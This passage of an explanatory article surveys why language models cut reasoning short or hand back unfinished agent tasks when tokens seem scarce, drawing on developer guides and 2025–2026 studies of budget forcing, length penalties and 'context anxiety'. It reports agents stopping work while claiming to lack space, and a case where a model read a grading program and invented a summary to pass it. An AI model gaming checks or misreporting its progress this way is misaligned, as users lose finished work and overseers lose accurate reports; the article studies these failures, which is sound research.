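# Budget-aware reward hacking: language models that stop early when tokens seem to be running out

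## Token limits, reasoning models and reward hacking

Budget-aware reward hacking is a name for the tendency of some language models to shorten their reasoning, rush an answer or leave a task unfinished when they seem to be running out of tokens, sometimes with plenty left. Tokens are the units developers use to measure text, often a word or part of one. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It is still an open question whether the behaviour is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training reward while failing to do what its designers wanted.

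Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs, to update forty files of an old program to use a new library. The agent converts twenty-two files using 80,000 of its 200,000 tokens. At that rate, the other eighteen would take about 65,000 of the remaining 120,000. The agent nevertheless writes that it is running out of space, summarises its progress and suggests that the developer open a new session for the rest.

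The numbers are invented, but developers have described each part of the scene. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to one of its 2026 models, says that in very long sessions the model can occasionally suggest starting a new one, offer to summarise and hand off, or trim its own work. This happens most often when the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes an earlier Claude model leaving tasks incomplete with plenty of tokens left. Both are developers' general observations, without a rate or a logged run.

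The agent in the example stopped on its own before reaching its limit. If it had reached the limit, the software would have truncated its output, perhaps halfway through a line of code. In the interface that Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents, a response that hits the output cap has a code naming that cap, while a response that the model ends itself has the ordinary code for a finished turn, whether or not the work is finished. An operator can therefore count truncations from the logs, but has to inspect the work to find an early handover.

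### Tokens, reasoning traces and the context window

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text currently in the model's context window. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer, in which it tries approaches, checks steps and sometimes corrects a mistake. The trace is made of tokens, like the answer, so longer reasoning takes up more of the context window and costs more money.

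The context window is the most tokens a model can hold at once, including its own reasoning and output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for older ones. Nearly everything counts towards the limit, including the operator's instructions, all messages, images, documents, tool descriptions and reasoning traces. Some earlier Claude models drop the traces from previous turns, while newer ones keep them by default, so the same conversation can fill two models' windows at different speeds.

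Agents fill the context window faster than chatbots do. An agent works in a loop in which the model requests a tool, software called the harness runs it, and the result goes back into the context for the next step. Each file the agent opens and each error message it receives takes up room until something removes it.

Many harnesses remove earlier parts of the history. In compaction, the harness replaces them with a summary so that work can continue, but any detail the summary leaves out is lost. A full window therefore interrupts the task but doesn't necessarily end it, though the model can't take this into account unless the information is in its context. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers whose harness uses compaction to say so in the prompt, because Claude may otherwise try to wrap up as it nears the limit. This advice is again based on Anthropic's experience, without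 published measurements, but it suggests one innocent explanation for stopping early. The model may track its remaining tokens correctly but be wrong about what happens when they run out.

### Three kinds of limit

"Out of tokens" can mean three different things, and confusing them makes early endings hard to judge.

The context window depends on the model and the service that runs it. Anthropic's API rejects a request if the input alone exceeds the window. With recent models, generation stops if the window fills up while the model is writing.

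The developer sets a cap on the output of each response, which can be as high as 128,000 tokens on Claude models with a million-token window. Reasoning and reply both count toward the cap, so a model can use it up on reasoning and never finish the reply. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that at the highest effort settings, the model may waste tokens by drafting much of a long document in its reasoning and then writing it out again in the reply. The guide suggests telling the model about the cap and that reaching it will cut off the response.

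An advisory budget is only a number stated to the model. With Anthropic's task budgets, for example, the developer sets a total for a whole job, and the service shows the model a running countdown. Anthropic calls the total "a soft hint, not a hard cap". One example in the documentation is a security audit with a stated budget of 100,000 tokens. The model uses 5,000 tokens on reasoning and a first tool request, leaving 95,000. The tool's result takes 2,800 tokens and the next round of reasoning 4,000, leaving 88,200. A second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 leave 81,000. The client resends the whole conversation with every request, but the countdown subtracts each piece of text only once.

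The advisory budget spans many responses and the output cap applies to one, so either can be larger. The documentation's sample code pairs a stated budget of 64,000 tokens with an output cap of 128,000. An agent that reached the end of that budget could keep writing without being cut off. But the developer presumably chose 64,000 for a reason, such as cost, and Anthropic says the feature is partly meant to let the agent summarise findings and report progress as the budget runs out. The company's Fable 5 guide treats similar behaviours as a nuisance to prevent through prompting. Whether such a handover is obedience or a fault depends on what the person who set the budget wanted.

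### How training rewards behaviour

Reasoning models gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and sample several attempts. A checker, often a short program, scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely, and moves on to the next task.

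Suppose that three of eight attempts reach the right answer and score 1, while the other five score 0. Because the checker grades only the answer, training in the simplest form of the method makes every part of the three successful attempts more likely. That includes the step that solved the problem, any pointless detour, and the point at which the model stopped reasoning. The model can therefore develop habits about length even if nobody decided to reward length.

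Some developers reward brevity in training through a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer outputs so that the shorter of two correct answers scores higher. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a technical report on NVIDIA's agent harness, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) note that the developers of the model Kimi K3 penalised overly long attempts during reinforcement learning. The report conjectures, but does not test, that this may have taught the model to save tokens even when space remains.

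Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designers wanted. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) give an example unrelated to length. They asked models to complete a set of written tasks, left the file for one task empty, and told the models that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary in the format that would pass.

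Some writers reserve the term "reward hacking" for exploits that a model finds during training, while others extend it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including after release. The distinction matters for early stopping because developers mostly see it in released models, where there is no training reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that in four pairs of open-weight models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. This makes it plausible that models learn exploits in training, but none of the eight test settings involves a token budget, so the comparison doesn't test whether early stopping is one of them. A program with eighteen files unconverted would also probably fail its tests, so anyone who calls the coding agent's handover a reward hack needs to explain how stopping early ever earned a good score.

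### What counts as early stopping

Early stopping here means ending reasoning or a task because tokens seem short, when continuing was possible and would probably have improved the result. (Machine-learning engineers use the same words for halting a model's training before it fits the training data too closely, which is unrelated.)

Truncation falls outside the definition because a truncated model could not continue. A model that finishes early to avoid truncation is harder to classify, because a short answer may have been the best one available if the limit was real and close.

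Efficient stopping is different from budget-aware reward hacking. A model that solves an equation, checks the solution and answers after 500 of its 10,000 tokens loses nothing by leaving the other 9,500 unused. But a well-judged short trace and a rushed one can look much the same. Telling them apart requires letting the model continue, or rerunning the problem with a larger apparent budget, and checking whether the answers improve.

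Agents also stop for reasons unrelated to tokens. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, deep into a long session, can announce a command and end its turn without running it, or pause to ask for permission it does not need. The company's guide lists these behaviors separately from concern about context. In practice, the causes may be hard to separate, since both kinds of stopping tend to appear late in long sessions. Anthropic's suggested prompt for Fable 5.1 addresses both by telling the model to carry out the steps it announces and adding, "Do not stop because the context or session is long."

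Early stopping can also be confused with the harm that long contexts do by themselves. As the number of tokens in the window grows, models become less accurate and worse at recalling what the window contains, a decline that Anthropic and others call context rot. An agent with context rot may forget an instruction from an hour earlier without cutting its work short. Context rot depends on how much text is in the window, whereas early stopping depends on how much room seems to be left. Both change together in a long session, so poor work near the end of a window is weak evidence of either. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated budget.

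### Three behaviours called "context anxiety"

Much of the writing on the subject uses the phrase "context anxiety". The phrase does not imply that models feel anxious, and different authors use it for different behaviours.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used the term "context anxiety" in 2025 to describe a model taking shortcuts or leaving work undone as it approaches what it takes to be the end of its context window. Anthropic later used the term in the same sense in an account of building harnesses for long coding jobs, and distinguished the behaviour from the loss of coherence that occurs as the window fills. The handover of the eighteen files is an example of context anxiety.

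*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) examines models that declare a task too long to attempt. Its main test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one at a time without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twelve disks need 4,095. Some models say that writing out the moves would exceed their capacity and give up, even though the researchers chose puzzles that fit within the models' limits. This is a mistake about how many tokens the task needs, and a model could make it even with an accurate count of the tokens it has left. To separate these refusals from genuine attempts that failed, the researchers had a panel of language models search the reasoning traces for statements that the task was too much. Such statements are good but not conclusive evidence of why a model gave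 up.

Devoto and colleagues apply the phrase to summarising history too soon. They let models decide when to compact their context and measured how full it was at the first compaction. With a budget of 128,000 tokens and an instruction to consider compacting only at 85% of it, Kimi K3 waited until about 84% in the median task. Without that instruction, the figure fell to 29%. They cite the Tower of Hanoi work as their source for the phrase, but a misread budget is a less natural explanation here because the harness gave the models a live indicator of how much context they had used. Compacting early is also different from stopping early, because an agent that compacts at 29% frees room and continues the task, though it may discard details it will need later.

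## How a model is told, or guesses, how many tokens remain

A language model has no built-in count of the tokens it has left, because the limits are settings in the software that runs it. It has to guess unless something writes a count into its context, as NVIDIA's harness did with its live indicator.

To guess how many tokens remain, a model needs to know how many it has used and what the limit is. The text gives some evidence of how many it has used. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time without token counts, and adding the counts raised accuracy to 93% to 100%. Models can therefore compare the lengths of two finished texts fairly well, though that is easier than counting the tokens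 in a trace they are still writing.

A conversation reads the same whether the service allows 200,000 tokens or a million, so a model can't infer the limit from the text. The developer can also change the output cap from one request to the next. A model might assume limits that were common during its training, but that is a conjecture.

Some models are poor at tracking the length of their own reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found that on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 often reasoned for far longer than the prompt asked. The researchers then trained a model to combine given numbers into an equation, and rewarded it for finishing close to a stated token budget. During training, they tightened the allowed gap from the budget from 600 tokens to 100. The model learned to stay near the budget without a counter,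 and in one trace it estimated that it had used about 300 tokens. The puzzles were short and similar, so it may have learned how long such a trace usually runs rather than how to count. Its accuracy also stayed below that of a model trained without the budget reward.

An agent also has to estimate how much work is left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments and found that stronger agents were not reliably better at this, with a correlation of only about 0.35.

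### Context awareness in two Claude models

Anthropic's service automatically tells two of the company's models how many tokens remain, so they don't have to guess. It writes the size of the context window, 200,000 tokens, into the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. After each tool call, it adds an update, for example that the conversation has used 35,000 tokens and has 165,000 left.

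Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced "built-in context awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the count of remaining tokens comes from outside the model. The announcement reports a 39% improvement on an internal search evaluation from two companion features, which clear old tool results and store notes in files. It gives no figure for the effect of the token count.

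According to Anthropic's documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these lines, and the company has since deprecated Sonnet 4.5. Newer Claude models, including all those with million-token windows, get no automatic count. If a countdown appears in Claude Fable 5's context, the developer has supplied it through the harness or by setting a task budget.

The automatic count updates after tool calls, so it becomes outdated when the model reasons at length between them. It also covers only the context window, so the model learns nothing from it about the output cap or whether the harness uses compaction. The unfinished tasks that Cognition described came from Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models with context awareness, so an automatic count doesn't seem to be enough to prevent early stopping.

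### Task budgets

Most newer Claude models support task budgets, which are still in beta. A budget must be at least 20,000 tokens, and the countdown updates while the model reasons and writes as well as when tool results arrive. The budget covers one agentic turn, which is everything the model does in response to one user message, however many requests that takes.

In the security audit described earlier, the service deducted 19,000 tokens from the budget. The client, which resent the history each time, sent about 20 tokens in its first request, 7,800 in its second and 13,000 in its third, or 20,820 in all. The two totals are close only because the job was short. Over fifty requests, the repeated history would far exceed the new text, and a developer who sized the budget from the tokens sent would set it much too high. Anthropic recommends running typical tasks without a budget, adding up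 the generated tokens and tool results for each, and starting from the 99th percentile, which 99 in 100 tasks stay under. A much smaller budget would make tokens appear short to the model even on ordinary jobs.

The countdown can also mislead the model. If the developer's own code summarises the history, the service has no record of how many tokens the removed messages used, so the code has to pass on the number remaining. In Anthropic's example, a job has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens, and the code passes on 83,000. If it didn't, the countdown would go back to 128,000. The opposite mistake is more relevant to early stopping, because the model sees fewer tokens than it has. This happens when a developer subtracts past usage on every request while still sending the full history, which makes the service count the same tokens twice.

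A countdown can also start too low without any mistake by the developer. A new user message starts a new turn with a fresh budget, but the countdown currently subtracts earlier turns that remain in the context. If an agent ends its turn because its budget ran out and the user replies "Continue," the agent gets a new budget, but its countdown may start out low. Anthropic documents this way of counting but doesn't report how models respond to it.

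Anthropic says that under adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model decides how much to reason, reasoning "scales down as the budget depletes". Shorter reasoning traces near the end of a task budget are therefore intended. Anthropic publishes no measurements of how much shorter they get or how this affects the quality of the work.

### Markers inside the reasoning trace

In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that stating a budget once in the prompt is not enough, because the model needs reminders as it writes. Their software inserts a special marker token into the reasoning trace at each eighth of the budget. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a marker appears every 500. Each marker stands for a fraction of the budget, so the same eight work for any total. Markers at a fixed interval of 50 tokens would require 200 different ones for a budget of 10,000.

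The researchers trained two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the models imitated solutions to 41,000 problems. Each solution received a budget equal to its own length rounded up to the next multiple of 50, so a solution of 1,230 tokens got a budget of 1,250. The researchers kept the gap small to teach the models to stop when they had finished, without padding. But as a result, none of these solutions had more than 49 tokens to spare.

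The second stage was reinforcement learning on 14,000 mathematics problems. For an answer of n tokens and a budget of B, the reward was:

reward = 0.7 × correctness + 0.15 × format + 0.15 × length score

length score = max(1 − γ × ((B − n) / B)², 0)

Correctness and format each count as 1 or 0. The factor γ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for answers over it. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a correct, well-formatted answer earns the full reward of 1 at exactly 4,000 tokens, 0.9625 at 2,000 and 0.85 at 5,000. The reward therefore carries a small penalty for finishing early and a much larger one for running over.

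Wen and colleagues compared the 1.5-billion-parameter version of BudgetThinker with the original model and with ThinkPrune, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to shorten reasoning but has no markers. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AMC 2023, BudgetThinker's accuracy was on average 4.2% higher than the original model's and 5.7% higher than ThinkPrune's. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, all three had about the same accuracy. ThinkPrune often ended its reasoning with much of the budget unused, which the researchers say can hurt it on complex problems. This looks like early stopping, but they did not extend those traces to see whether the answers improved.

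The two methods differ in both training and markers, so comparing them can't show what the markers contribute. A better test kept BudgetThinker's reinforcement learning and changed only the markers. On MATH-500, the version with eight proportional markers did better than versions with no markers, a marker every 50 tokens, or a marker every 250 tokens. The 250-token version did better than the 50-token version, so more frequent reminders were not more useful, at least in this small model.

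In all these tests the software cut the reasoning off at the stated budget and allowed 50 more tokens for the answer. The stated and real limits moved together, so some of the gain may come from finishing in time. The experiments don't show what the model would do if the markers indicated that the budget was nearly gone while plenty of tokens remained.

### A number in the prompt

The simplest way to tell a model its token budget is to state it in the prompt. To isolate the effect of the stated budget, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the real limit fixed. Two experiments from 2026 do this, or come close, for single answers.

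*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on nearly 3,800 coding tasks, with a real output limit of 32,000 tokens. In one condition, the prompt also included a request to use no more than 8,000 tokens for reasoning. With that request, the share of OLMo3-7B's traces longer than 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22%. Most of the other models changed much less, and OpenReason-7B exceeded 8,000 tokens more often than it did without the request. This measure can't detect cuts to reasoning that was already under 8,000 tokens, such as from 6,000 to 3,000, so it may miss part of the effect.

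The largest model, Qwen3-32B, kept most of its accuracy when the prompt included the number. It lost far more accuracy, 17 to 19 percentage points, under two prompts without a number, although it had rarely run out of tokens to begin with. One prompt asked for brief reasoning, and the other told the model to consider a few key points instead of working step by step. A general request for brevity may therefore reduce accuracy more than a specific budget does, at least for this model.

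Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two Qwen3 models to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark while keeping their reasoning to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. The results are means over five runs.

| Stated budget | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
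| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Lowering the budget stated in the prompt from 1,024 to 256 tokens shortened the reasoning by 41% in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. Accuracy did not suffer, and Verma attributes the small differences to chance. The models still overshot small budgets and left large ones partly unused, so Verma concludes that the prompt did not control the length, which is right if control means hitting the target.

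This is the most direct evidence here that a stated budget alone can shorten a single answer, but it comes from a single-author book, covers two models from one family, and uses problems easy enough that the extra reasoning was apparently unnecessary. Verma's chapter also doesn't give the real output cap, so readers have to assume it stayed the same. Shortening an answer without losing accuracy is efficient stopping, and testing for early stopping would require repeating the experiment on problems where the last few hundred tokens matter.

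A very small budget in the prompt can make the answer longer. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), researchers lowered the stated budget step by step and saw the output shrink at first and then grow again. With a budget of 10 tokens, the model used far more tokens than it did with a reasonable budget. They suggest that the model stops following a limit it cannot meet.

Developers can impose a firm limit without telling the model how many tokens remain. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of two small Qwen models that sometimes reasoned without ever reaching an answer. Mellum2's developers set vLLM, a widely used program for running models, to force the reasoning to end after 32,000 tokens.

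### Urgency, clocks and unenforced budgets

A model can also get a hint of scarcity without seeing a token count. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions, without changing any limit. Average output length fell by 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy changed little on the two easier sets, and five of the six models scored higher on GPQA with the added sentence. The strongest model, QwQ-32B, improved from 59.5% to 62.4% on GPQA while writing 7.5% less.

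In their next experiment, a model moved through a grid to find a bomb before it went off, and every token of reasoning used up time (for instance, 500 tokens took five seconds). The model saw the remaining seconds at each step. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as time ran down, but kept a steady length in a version of the game without a clock. Qwen-2.5-72B, which was already brief, hardly changed. This is controlled evidence that some models shorten their reasoning in response to a falling count, but the time limit was real and reasoning counted against it, so it made sense to be brief.

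In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, that repaired faulty Python functions over several attempts. In one condition, the prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens, but nothing enforced it, and the run could continue up to an undisclosed ceiling of 40,000. The agent solved 76.5% of tasks in this condition and 73.5% with no stated budget, though it should have solved fewer if the small budget had made it stop early. It used 8% fewer tokens than with no stated budget, but still used about six times the stated budget on average.

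The researchers also tested whether an enforced budget works better when the agent knows about it. They compared the announcement with a neutral sentence of similar length, because any added sentence might change the agent's behaviour. Under the same enforced cap, the neutral sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over no sentence. The small gain from the unenforced budget may also come from adding a sentence, since that comparison had no neutral sentence. The success rate was 2.8 points lower with the cap announced than with the neutral sentence, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 higher. With a tighter cap, the difference was 4.2 points, and the interval just excluded zero. A countdown shown at every turn made almost no difference, with 58.0% of runs solved against 58.7% for a neutral line.

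These budgets also worked differently from Anthropic's. Nabi and colleagues counted the whole history again at every call, so 1,532 tokens were enough for only about two attempts. Their harness prompted the agent for another repair until the tests passed or the run reached a limit, and the agent could quit only by sending three replies without code. An experiment like this can detect rushed repairs, but it gives an agent little opportunity to declare that space is short and hand the work back, which is the behavior developers complain about.

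## What is lost when reasoning is cut short

Researchers can estimate the value of further reasoning by interrupting a reasoning trace, making the model answer, and comparing that answer with the one it gives after reasoning to the end. Most studies that do this are meant to make models cheaper to run. In these studies, the same kind of interruption can leave accuracy unchanged on one task and eliminate most of it on another.

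### Budget forcing

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, the method behind several of these experiments. Many open reasoning models write a marker between their reasoning trace and their reply. In budget forcing, software counts the tokens in the trace and inserts the marker if the model hasn't written it by the time the count reaches the budget. The model has learned that a reply follows the marker, so it starts to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

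The model gets no warning that its reasoning will be cut short, so its trace up to that point is the same one it would have written without the cut. A change in the answer therefore comes from the missing reasoning and not from a reaction to the budget.

Unlike truncation, budget forcing gives the model a chance to answer, but the model may not use it. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on long reasoning traces and then applied budget forcing. Sometimes the model kept correcting itself after the software had asked for a final answer, and ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

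The method can also lengthen a trace. When the model is about to stop too soon, the software inserts the word "Wait" so that it continues. In Tarunokusumo and Cunha's illustration, a model calculates 2 + 3 × (4 − 2) as 10 because it adds before multiplying. After "Wait", it corrects the answer to 8.

### Answers that arrive before the reasoning ends

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) used forced answers to track models' answers as they worked through a problem. At up to 14 points in each trace, Dong, Qin and Shah copied the text so far, added the end marker and the words "Final answer:", and recorded what the model wrote. The original trace then continued undisturbed.

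In one problem, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and gave these answers along the way:

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

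The model had the right answer by token 512 and used the rest of the trace to confirm it. Stopping there would have saved about half the tokens without changing the answer, while stopping at 384 would have produced 119. But only someone with the answer key could tell that 512 was a safe place to stop. The first two answers were both 99, Allen's present age, so a rule that stopped when two successive answers matched would have returned 99.

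Dong and colleagues call a question lost if the model gets it right after reasoning to the end but wrong when the software stops it early. Stopping can also rescue a question, if further reasoning would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. So:

drop in accuracy = share of questions lost − share of questions rescued

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, a fixed budget changed Qwen3-32B's answers from right to wrong on an average of 1.0% of the questions. Its accuracy still rose from 63.0% to 63.7%, so stopping early also changed about 1.7% from wrong to right. These differences are tiny for so few questions, but they show how average accuracy can stay the same even when stopping early spoils some answers.

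The researchers then looked for the shortest fixed budget that would keep losses to 5% of questions, with 95% confidence. For Qwen3-32B, this budget saved 33.6% of the tokens on school mathematics questions from GSM8K and 18.3% on the harder MATH-500. It saved only 4.7% on GPQA-Diamond, probably because some answers arrive very late. Among the GPQA-Diamond questions that the two Qwen3 models eventually got right, one in ten had no stable answer until somewhere between 5,800 and 7,500 tokens.

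A budget that is safe on one kind of task can therefore cause large losses on another. When Dong and colleagues moved budgets between benchmarks, losses exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases, and in 17 of those the budget came from a benchmark with shorter traces. With a budget chosen on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500, and the worst transfer lost 50.8%. A model that learned from short problems in training how long to reason might also stop too early on long ones, but this is conjecture, because software applied the limit in these tests.

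### When a partial trace is worse than none

In the age problem, the answers after 256 and 384 tokens were no better than the answer after zero tokens. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger effect. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on AIME problems. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, which they call the optimal number, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that. In another condition, they prompted the model to answer without written reasoning.

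At half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when its reasoning was cut short and 53% when it answered without reasoning. At 30%, it solved 7% and 47%. Gemini 3 Flash, limited to a tenth of its usual tokens, solved 17% with reasoning and 67% without. Grok 4.1 was an exception and still solved 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens. Reasoning is still useful. On HMMT, a harder competition, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 solved only 3% to 10% of the problems when they had to answer directly, even with no token limit.

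Su and colleagues suggest that a reasoning trace cut off partway leaves the model in an inconsistent state. The trace may introduce a variable without finding its value, or set out premises without reaching the conclusion. A model that has to answer at that point may fill the gap with steps that contradict what it has already written, whereas a model that answers directly has no unfinished argument to build on. The researchers also found that models coped better with token limits when they reasoned in code than when they reasoned in comments. With 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43% of the problems using code and none using comments. The researchers think an unfinished loop still shows what the calculation was meant to do.

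All of this is hypothesis, and there is a more mundane explanation. Su and colleagues don't say how they enforced the limits, or whether they inserted an end marker. If the limit simply cut off the output, many runs would have contained no answer and scored zero, whether or not the partial reasoning was misleading. The direct answers had limits too, but each was a share of that condition's own usual length, so the two conditions had different numbers of tokens. The sample also looks small. The percentages all fit fractions of thirty, the number of problems in one year of AIME, so 53% against 17% may be 16 problems against 5. Nobody has explained Grok 4.1's resilience, which Su and colleagues leave to future work.

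### Forced stops in code generation

Twist and colleagues did insert the marker when they ran their seven open models on the coding tasks. They forced stops at 4,000-token intervals from 0 to 28,000, with an overall output limit of 32,000. For most models, average accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levelled off. Partial reasoning was usually better than none, which makes the *Broken Chains* result look less general. OpenReason-7B was the clearest exception. Its average accuracy across all the tasks was highest when it had to answer immediately, though it too tended to benefit from longer reasoning on the harder programming problems.

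Several models did better with a forced stop than without one. CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 percentage points at a moderate budget, and Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also beat their unrestricted scores. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B roughly matched theirs. The researchers picked each model's best stopping point after seeing the results, so someone choosing a budget in advance should expect smaller gains.

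A forced stop can raise accuracy because these models often failed to stop by themselves. Twist and colleagues use the term "reasoning-trace overflow" for cases where the trace takes up all 32,000 tokens and the model never writes any code. Qwen3-8B did this on about 21% of tasks. Of all overflowed outputs, 94% contained a loop, meaning a passage of at least 2,000 characters that repeated the same text at least three times. Interrupting a loop loses nothing and leaves room for an answer. Llama-R1-8B generated roughly 300,000 tokens per correct answer when it reasoned freely, and 61,000 with its best forced stop.

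However, length alone was a poor sign of trouble. Among the traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer, 99% contained no loop. The larger models used their reasoning well on difficult problems. Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher with reasoning than without it on LiveCodeBench and 30 points higher on CodeContests, both sets of competitive programming problems, and its accuracy often kept improving when it was stopped later. On shorter questions about the inputs and outputs of small Python functions, the Qwen models got most of the benefit of reasoning within the first few thousand tokens. Stopping at 4,000 tokens would therefore do little harm on these questions but a good deal of harm on the programming problems.

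Asking a model to limit its reasoning was much less effective than forcing it to, and not only for the 8,000-token request described earlier. Even with the prompt that worked best for each model, Llama-R1-8B overflowed on more than 34% of tasks and CodeReason-7B on more than 45%. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that limits stated in the prompt failed, which they thought was because the model couldn't reliably count tokens. Even an accurate count wouldn't help a model caught in a loop.

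### Traces that never end

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) studied the same failure in mathematics in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens each. The model finished reasoning on its own in 56.5% of the runs, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those answers were right. The other 43.5% of runs reached the limit before the model finished, and only 11.5% of them produced a right answer.

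Difficulty explains only part of this split. Even among the easiest third of the problems, the model got 95.5% right when it finished and 18.2% when it did not. To check that the model hadn't memorised old problems, the researchers also tested it on the thirty problems from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. It solved all eleven of the problems it finished and none of the other nineteen.

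A model may finish because it has found the answer, so making it finish wouldn't necessarily make it right. An unfinished trace never leads to a proper reply, so the grader had to look for an answer in the partial text. The rate of endless traces may also be inflated, because the researchers made the model choose the most probable token every time. DeepSeek advises against this setting because it encourages repetition.

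Using budget forcing on GSM8K and MATH-500, Oladri and colleagues found that 256 tokens of reasoning were enough for 95% of the accuracy the model reached without a budget, and concluded that routine mathematics needs no more. Dong and colleagues' measurements of the same model cast doubt on that. Its GSM8K traces averaged only 189 tokens, so a budget of 256 would often have cut nothing. Its MATH-500 traces averaged 2,767 tokens, and the fixed budget that kept losses within 5% there saved only 22.9% of them. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Dong and colleagues allowed 48 tokens for a forced answer, while Oladri and colleagues allowed a full reply. The model could carry on working in that reply, so a short reasoning trace doesn't prove that it needed little reasoning.

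Both groups also used simple classifiers to predict the outcome from the model's internal activations, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Oladri and colleagues reached about 0.61 at predicting, from the first 150 tokens, whether a trace would end. Dong and colleagues reached 0.69 to 0.73 at predicting whether it was safe to stop Qwen3-8B. More powerful classifiers might do better, but so far there is only weak evidence that models' activations contain a usable signal of when further reasoning has become pointless.

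### A forced cut is not a choice to stop

In all these experiments, the software set the stopping point, using a token count or another rule. A fixed budget can end a trace halfway through an equation, whereas a model that ends its own reasoning can finish the step first. A model that has access to its token budget can also use a shorter method from the start when the budget is small. Forced cuts may therefore overstate the harm of early stopping. They may also understate it, because a model that stops before attempting a task has no partial work to base an answer on.

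Comparing traces that models ended by themselves has the opposite problem, because it can make early stopping look beneficial. Muennighoff and colleagues found that traces ending early were more often right, probably because the model was on the right track from the start. Results from models that stop because they have the answer don't show how accurate a model is when it stops because tokens seem to be running out.

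Researchers could help separate the two by using budget forcing to lengthen traces that a model had ended under a small stated budget. They would need to do the same with a large stated budget for comparison, because adding "Wait" can itself prompt a correction or lead a model to abandon a correct answer. None of these studies ran that test.

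## How reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop early

Reinforcement learning can change where a model ends its own reasoning, whereas budget forcing ends it from outside. Developers make the reward depend on length either by cutting attempts off at a limit, so that long ones never reach an answer, or by adding a length penalty. Both methods can teach a model to drop useless repetition, but they can also reward it for abandoning reasoning that would have improved the answer.

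### Zero reward past a hard limit

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, trained three open reasoning models on competition mathematics and discarded everything a model wrote after the first L tokens. The reward was:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

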